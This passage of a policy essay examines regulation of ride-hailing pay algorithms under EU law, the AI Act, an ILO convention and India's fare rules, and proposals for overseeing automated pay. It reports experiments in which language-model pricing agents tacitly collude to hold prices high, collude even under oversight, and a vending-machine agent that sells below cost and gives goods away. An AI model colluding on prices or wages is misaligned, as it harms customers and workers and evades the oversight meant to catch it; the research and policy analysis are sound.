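This exclusion may not apply to Uber's drivers. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Uber, finding that a ride service it ran in Spain was a transport service and not merely an online intermediary. If the same applies to Uber's current services, its drivers fall outside the 2019 regulation and Article 11 covers them. Drivers on an app that only connects passengers with independent taxis would probably lose the right under Article 11. This gives platforms another reason to present themselves as intermediaries.

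### Article 13: consultation for employees only

Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before making decisions likely to introduce automated systems or change them substantially. The representatives can choose an expert to help them. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must cover the expert's reasonable expenses. This gives unions a chance to examine a new pay system before it starts, but the platform can go ahead without their agreement.

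Self-employed workers do not have this right. They do have the rights to information and human oversight, because the EU based those on data protection law, which covers everyone. Consultation and the safety rules come from labour law. The safety rules, which protect only employees, forbid platforms from using software in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers, which might include some completion bonuses.

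Employment status therefore determines who has a say in advance. The directive makes it easier to claim that status, but for existing contracts, its presumption of employment applies only to the period from 2 December 2026. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees in a case brought by the union FNV, according to Eurofound (2026).

Data protection authorities enforce the rules on automated systems where personal data is involved, and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Courts can also order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, which would help with the disputes over take rates and insurance costs.

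### After the deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver survey reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws that give platform workers employment status. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch.

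On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It can go further by opening infringement proceedings, which can end in fines from the Court of Justice, but this takes a long time. In 2025, more than three years after the deadline for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers, Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay.

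Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska. The directive does not allow governments to use it to justify reducing protection.

Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, drivers there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. The GDPR applies without national legislation, so its Article 22 remains the main protection in most of the EU. The directive does not apply in Britain, which has left the EU.

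### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) sets duties for AI systems in uses that it classes as high-risk. One such use is making decisions that affect the terms of work-related relationships, including, according to the Act's introduction, those of people who work through platforms. The Act does not name pay, but AI that sets pay offers very probably counts as high-risk because pay is one of the main terms of any job. Matching software also counts if it assigns jobs based on a person's behaviour or traits, but probably not if it considers only distance. A fixed tariff that a computer applies mechanically would fall outside the Act.

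Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that people can supervise and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign competent people to do so and inform the affected workers. Metikoš criticised the original proposal for giving affected people no right to an explanation, but the final Act includes one for high-risk systems.

These rules do not help drivers yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. Those for employment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028.

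### The international treaty

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. Simet and Bacciarelli call on governments to ratify it and expect it to set a minimum standard worldwide. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after a second country ratifies it. The United States, where Uber and Lyft are based, has ratified only 14 of the organisation's more than 190 conventions.

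### Limiting the numbers in India

European law mostly regulates how a platform makes decisions. A platform that discloses its parameters, evaluates their effects and answers workers' questions can still keep any share of the fare. India directly limits both fares and drivers' shares. Its transport ministry's Motor Vehicle Aggregator Guidelines of July 2025 allow a platform to charge between half and twice a base fare set by the state government. Drivers who use their own vehicles must receive at least 80 per cent of what the guidelines call the driver fare, and those who drive the platform's vehicles at least 60 per cent. The 2020 guidelines capped surge at 1.5 times the base fare.

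In the concert example, where the usual price is $10 and the market clears at $16, the old cap would have held the price at $15. Customers would have requested 170 rides an hour and drivers would have supplied 150, leaving 20 requests unfilled. The new $20 cap would allow the price to reach $16. If no extra drivers responded, though, the price would need to reach $22, and the new cap would leave a small shortage.

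The 80 per cent rule limits what a platform can gain by setting fares and pay separately. In the earlier example, the customer's price rose from $30 to $40, while the driver's offer rose only from $18 to $20. If the whole price counted as driver fare, the driver would have to receive at least $24 at the lower price and $32 at the higher one. An inspector could check this from the fare and the payment without knowing anything about the software.

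The limits apply only in states that adopt the guidelines, because state governments license the platforms. A minimum share of the fare, like Lyft's guarantee, also does nothing for a driver who waits an hour between trips. Platforms can also satisfy the rule by charging drivers a flat fee instead of a commission, as Bharat Taxi does and as Uber began to do for auto-rickshaws in India in 2025, because the driver then keeps the whole fare. But a driver who pays a 100-rupee fee and takes 400 rupees in fares that day has still given up a quarter of the money.

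## Should pay algorithms be allowed to run themselves under oversight?

Neither the European directive nor the Indian guidelines require a person to approve a fare or pay offer before it appears on someone's phone. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* urges legislators to go further and ban companies from automatically calculating pay, bonuses and penalties from real-time data. At a minimum, it argues, workers should be able to predict their pay and examine how the company calculates it.

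### Speed, consistency and records

The usual argument for automatic pricing is speed. Uber updated its surge multiplier in each small zone of Manhattan every two minutes. If managers had to approve every price in a city with 100 such zones, they would have 72,000 to approve a day, and many would be out of date before anyone looked at them.

This justifies letting software adjust prices within a rule, but the rule itself changes slowly enough for people to approve each change. Uber sets its bonus budgets once a week, and platforms replace their pay formulas only every few years.

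Pay also does not have to change as quickly as fares. In Uber's experiment with guaranteed multipliers, drivers received a timetable of higher pay twice a week, and more of them worked in the higher-paid hours. Under a ban on real-time pay, a platform could still attract drivers for Saturday night by announcing higher pay in advance, but it could not do this when a storm or a broken-down train causes a sudden shortage. The platform could still raise fares then, and it would keep the increase unless the law required it to pass the money on to drivers.

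Defenders also point out that a human dispatcher can favour friends or punish a driver who complained, while a formula without personal data treats everyone alike. Research on Uber's published tariff supports them, since it traced the earnings gap between men and women to experience, driving speed and where they drove. But this argument supports the old tariff more than upfront offers, because drivers cannot tell whether those offers follow one rule for everyone. Software can also apply an unfair rule consistently, as Deliveroo's did when it treated couriers who were ill or on strike like any other absentees.

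Software can also keep better records than a dispatcher, whose reasons usually go unrecorded. A platform can store every offer along with the data and software version that produced it. An auditor could use these records to test past offers for personalised pay. The benefit depends on who can see the records, since the history drivers can download usually leaves out offers they declined.

### Setting the result and delegating the method

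Cohen and Sundararajan's idea of data-driven delegation relies on such records. A regulator decides what result it wants, the platform uses its own software to achieve it, and the regulator checks the data instead of approving the method. New York's minimum pay per trip works roughly this way, since the city lets Uber calculate an offer however it likes as long as the offer is high enough. Sundararajan also co-wrote the study of Lyft's guarantee.

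The weakness is that a platform held to one measure can adjust another, as New York found with lockouts and tipping screens.

A requirement on average pay is especially easy to meet. If a city requires an average of $25 per logged-in hour, a platform could pay every driver about $25, or it could pay 20% of drivers $45 and the rest $20. If the city also required that no more than 10% of drivers earn less than $22, the platform could comply by keeping its slowest drivers off the app. Each added rule prevents one workaround but leaves others. Delegation therefore works only if the regulator can see data on things it does not yet regulate and can change the rule when it finds a problem. New York could do both and still needed more than a year to fix its formula.

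### The company's objective

Uber sets its weekly bonus budgets to maximise a quantity that it chose and has never publicly defined. A different objective can change an offer even when the data stay the same. In the earlier example with a $30 fare, software that maximises the platform's margin offers $18, while software that maximises completed trips would offer $20 because more drivers would accept it.

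Defenders can reply that a human manager would also pursue the company's goals, and that a law can limit the result whatever the goal. With a legal minimum of $20, both pieces of software would make the same offer. The goal therefore matters most in decisions where no limit applies, such as which jobs a driver sees, where the software sends them next and how long they wait.

Workers also find these decisions hardest to contest. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who remain available for months while client invitations dry up. Search rankings and ratings influence who gets the work. Workers can appeal a suspension, but they have no decision to appeal when a job never appears on their screen.

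Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that European law relies too heavily on privacy rules. A company can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. Aloisi and De Stefano want unions to bargain over whether and how a company introduces algorithmic management systems, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence. The paper is about ordinary employment and was written ahead of the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act, but its argument applies at least as well to self-employed drivers, whose representatives don't even have a right to be consulted under the platform directive.

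### Low pay without an agreement

Platforms that compete for drivers might also learn to hold pay down without communicating. Suppose two platforms each earn $20 from a trip before paying the driver. A hundred drivers each take one trip an hour. They split evenly between the platforms when pay is equal, and ten switch to the higher-paying platform for each dollar of difference.

- If both platforms pay $15, each keeps $250 an hour, and neither can gain by changing its pay alone.
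- If both pay $12, each keeps $400.
- If one then raises its pay to $14, it attracts 70 drivers and keeps $420, until its rival responds.

If the response pushes pay back up to $15, the platform that raised pay first gains $20 for one hour, then loses $150 every hour after that. Software designed to maximize profit beyond the next hour will leave pay at $12, which costs the drivers a combined $300 an hour. Economists call this tacit collusion.

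Most research on the subject concerns prices that sellers charge. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs could arrive at high prices by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that those programs needed long training and competitors could exploit them, so they were unlikely to be much use to a real company. That made the risk seem small until 2024, when Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked agents built on GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old, to set prices and keep notes between rounds. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level.

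Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested how robust this is in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. The researchers told some agents to maximise long-term profit and others to consider only the present.

| Competing sellers | Price above competitive level |
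|---|---|
| Two, both long-term | 22% |
| Two, one long-term and one short-term | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Three, all long-term | 36% |
| Four, all long-term | 11% |
| Five, all long-term | 3% |

The long-term agents mentioned avoiding destructive price wars in their written reasoning. Other differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The results in the table offer little reassurance about ride-hailing, where two companies dominate many cities and both plan for the long term. Adding a third seller raised prices in this experiment, so a single new competitor might not help drivers either.

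Replacing the software may not undo the damage. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), researchers had agents built on GPT-6-Luna set prices in five two-seller markets, where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. Collusion formed in three markets, and in the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price. When the researchers replaced both agents in the colluding markets, the new ones rarely returned to the old price range, but only because they started near the highest price allowed. Five markets are too few to show how often this would happen.

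*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that learning algorithms settle at competitive prices if they learn to avoid actions with a poor average record. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes a newer type that, in some runs, reached collusive prices much faster than the programs of 2020. A regulator therefore cannot judge the risk of collusion just from knowing that a company uses a learning algorithm.

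### The evidence on pay

Dawid, Harting and Neugart's *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms* (2023) simulates two companies that post tasks and use learning software to set pay. In the model, competition should lead to a wage of 19.6, while the two companies would pay 5.2 if they acted together.

The result depended on experience replay, in which software learns from a sample of its past results instead of only the latest one. With replay, wages usually ended close to 19.6. Without it, they ended well below that level in all 100 runs and very close to 5.2 in most. When four or five companies competed, wages approached the competitive level with or without replay.

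Companies ordinarily need to see each other's wages to sustain collusion, because otherwise they cannot tell when a rival has raised its offer. Hiding the wages made little difference here, which matters for ride-hailing because Uber does not directly see what Lyft offers a driver. According to Ground News' *When the algorithm determines wages* (2026), researchers at the same German universities and Université Côte d'Azur have since reported that when only a few companies compete, learning systems can set very low wages without communicating.

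These are simulations in which each company posts one wage for similar tasks, whereas a ride-hailing platform makes a different offer for every trip. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how large the threat from self-learning systems is. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that after stations adopted pricing software, margins rose only in places with more than one station. If the software had only helped stations estimate demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without a local competitor.

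Low pay can also come from competition among workers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulated a gig market with AI agents as the workers and found that open bidding and flat fees made wages fall faster. The result could matter sooner for online tasks such as data labelling than for driving.

### Why competition law may not help

American law treats collusion as an agreement between parties, and software that learns to set prices may never make one. *Learning to Charge More* shows that high prices can persist even when no seller would punish a rival for undercutting.

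Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a case found by the computer scientists Natalie Collina and Eshwar Arunachaleswaran. One seller picks prices at random, with a high chance of very high ones. It ignores its rival's prices, so it cannot be threatening the rival. The rival's learning software still responds by raising its own prices, and the first seller profits by occasionally undercutting it.

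Some legislators have proposed banning pricing algorithms or communication between them. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) criticises the legal focus on open communication, because learning systems can coordinate through the market itself. Dawid and colleagues oppose a ban on algorithmic wage setting because it would also remove the savings from faster hiring. *Learning to Charge More* mentions a statistical audit regulators could use to check, from the data the algorithms collect, whether their behaviour is plausibly competitive.

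A pay floor applies regardless of intent. In the example with two platforms, a minimum of $15 a trip rules out the $12 outcome whether the companies agreed on it, their software learned it, or one of them dominated the market and reached it without collusion.

### What a human reviewer can see

Suppose a platform makes 10 million pay offers a day and its staff check 1 per cent of them, taking a minute for each. The checks would take about 1,667 hours a day, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts, and 9.9 million offers would still go unchecked.

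The reviewers would also miss an error that made every offer in a city 5 per cent too low, since an offer of $17.10 looks as plausible as one of $18. The error is much easier to find in the average of many offers. If offers average $18 and typically differ from that average by about $10, chance alone would move the average of 10,000 offers by only about 10 cents. A fall of 90 cents would stand out once analysts had allowed for changes in the length and timing of trips.

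Abraha, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth, legal scholars who want stronger rules for platforms, accepted on the Oxford Law Blogs that requiring a person in every decision would defeat the purpose of automation. They asked the EU to reserve only certain decisions for people, especially the decision to end someone's work, and the final directive does so.

In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Courts and regulators disagree about when a decision counts as fully automated, and one rule cannot fit credit, healthcare and employment. Human involvement can also make decisions worse. Adams-Prassl cites what Crootof, Kaminski and Price call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a person to a system does not necessarily combine the strengths of both,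 and the result can have the weaknesses of both.

Adams-Prassl would replace the general right with rules for each kind of decision. People could help design a system before it starts, review particular decisions afterwards and regularly examine its overall effects. Some decisions, such as dismissal, could still require a person.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising automated systems wears down the abilities that supervision requires. People who repeatedly approve what software proposes stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also lose practice at doing the task themselves. In 1983 Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

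Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from programmers who supervise AI coding agents, so it applies to pay systems only by analogy. The analogy is closest for staff who review suspensions or watch a dashboard that rarely shows a fault. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their skills and building in deliberate pauses. People also tend to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own, so a platform could have reviewers record a judgement on a disputed payment before showing them the software's decision.

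Pressure from superiors can undo the effect of oversight. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers colluded less under regulatory oversight, but a sense of urgency could keep prices high even then. Human managers who must meet a margin target face a similar temptation.

### What the Oxford options would change

The eight policy options in Adams-Prassl's *Regulating AI at Work*, published in 2026, follow the same approach. They would prohibit automated dismissal but not automated pay. For pay, they rely on information and review:

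- Employers would have to disclose the inputs, the logic and the weights of their systems.
- Workers could get a written explanation of a decision and have it corrected if the facts or reasons behind it were wrong.
- Workers' representatives could obtain individual records if the workers consented, and could bring collective lawsuits.
- Employers would assess the effects on earnings and other working conditions every year and publish the results, apart from confidential details.

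The EU directive requires an evaluation only every two years. Another option goes further than disclosure and would allow a system only if it is proportionate and strictly necessary for the employment contract, a legal duty or someone's vital interests. A platform needs to know where a driver is to offer a trip, but it would struggle to show that it needs the driver's record of refusals to calculate pay.

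These options still leave the level of pay to other laws. A driver could receive an accurate explanation of an $18 offer, confirm every fact in it, and have no grounds to request a correction.

### Conditions for letting the software run

If people cannot approve each price, they have to control the system in other ways. Six conditions come up repeatedly in proposals and in the experience of cities and platforms, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

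| Condition | Evidence so far | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fares and pay | Legal minimums in New York and Seattle raised base pay, though platforms and new workers eroded some of the gain | A set of limits that protects hourly earnings without lockouts |
| A stated objective | None from a working platform | Publishing what the software maximises, and over what period |
| Independent access to data | Audits by Uber drivers and Shipt shoppers found losses that company averages had hidden | Continuous access to every offer, including refused ones |
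| Notice and trials of changes | Staggered launches let researchers compare markets at Lyft and Uber | A duty to run a trial, with power to block the change |
| Worker representation | An experiment in three German firms | Joint control of a ride-hailing pay formula |
| A tested stop switch | Lyft has switched its matching system on and off across whole markets | Regular drills, and an outside body that can order a stop |

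Limits on the software have the best evidence behind them, and they matter more as it makes more decisions on its own. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes what happened when the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A minimum price equal to the cost of each item would have stopped the worst of this without anyone watching the machine.

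Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, an assumption that doesn't fit software that plans and adapts well. Limits on a system's results still work when its software changes.

A stated objective would have to include the period over which the software counts profit, because that period affected how far Keppo's agents raised prices. A regulator would also need to run the software in a test market to see what wage it reaches, since the objective would not be enough by itself. In Dawid's simulation, two versions of the software both pursued profit and differed only in a detail of how they learned, but one led to a wage near 19.6 and the other to a wage near 5.2.

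Trials need to be long and cover whole cities. When Uber raised fares, the gain in drivers' hourly earnings took about eight weeks to fade. A platform could change the pay formula in half of a group of similar cities, wait at least three months, and publish drivers' hourly earnings for both halves, counting waiting time as time worked.

Testing pay algorithms on simulated drivers could reveal some faults earlier. Wang and Fielbaum say that no previous study had given AI drivers a platform's real rules and checked whether the drivers would exploit them. Because their agents had no memory between decisions, Wang and Fielbaum regard their result as a lower bound on how much such drivers might learn to collude. Such simulations are cheap to run, but they cannot replace a trial with real drivers, who get tired and stop working.

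The evidence for worker representation comes from more conventional workplaces. Aloisi and De Stefano report that in the OECD's German experiment, consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Adams-Prassl describes how BT, the telecommunications company, consulted its repair workers when it designed software to assign their jobs. The company made the savings it had hoped for, and the workers kept some say over their schedules. Neither case involved a workforce that can double in size when pay improves, or bargaining over a pay formula.

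A stop switch is useful only if there is a sensible way to set fares and pay once the algorithm is off. The ordinary fare was a poor substitute for surge pricing in New York on New Year's Eve. Restarting the software may not help either, as *Sticky Collusion* showed with replacement agents. A platform would need a fallback tariff for both fares and pay, agreed in advance and high enough to keep drivers working. It could test the switch by using the tariff in one district for an hour and measuring waits, cancellations and earnings.

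The company also has little reason to stop a system that is profitable but harms drivers. Aloisi and De Stefano propose a duty to suspend harmful systems, and would hold the employer responsible even when another company supplied the software. The directive already protects staff from dismissal for overriding a platform's software, but those staff still work for the platform. An outside regulator with the power to order a switch to the fallback tariff would not have that conflict of interest, though it would need the platform's data quickly enough to know when to act.
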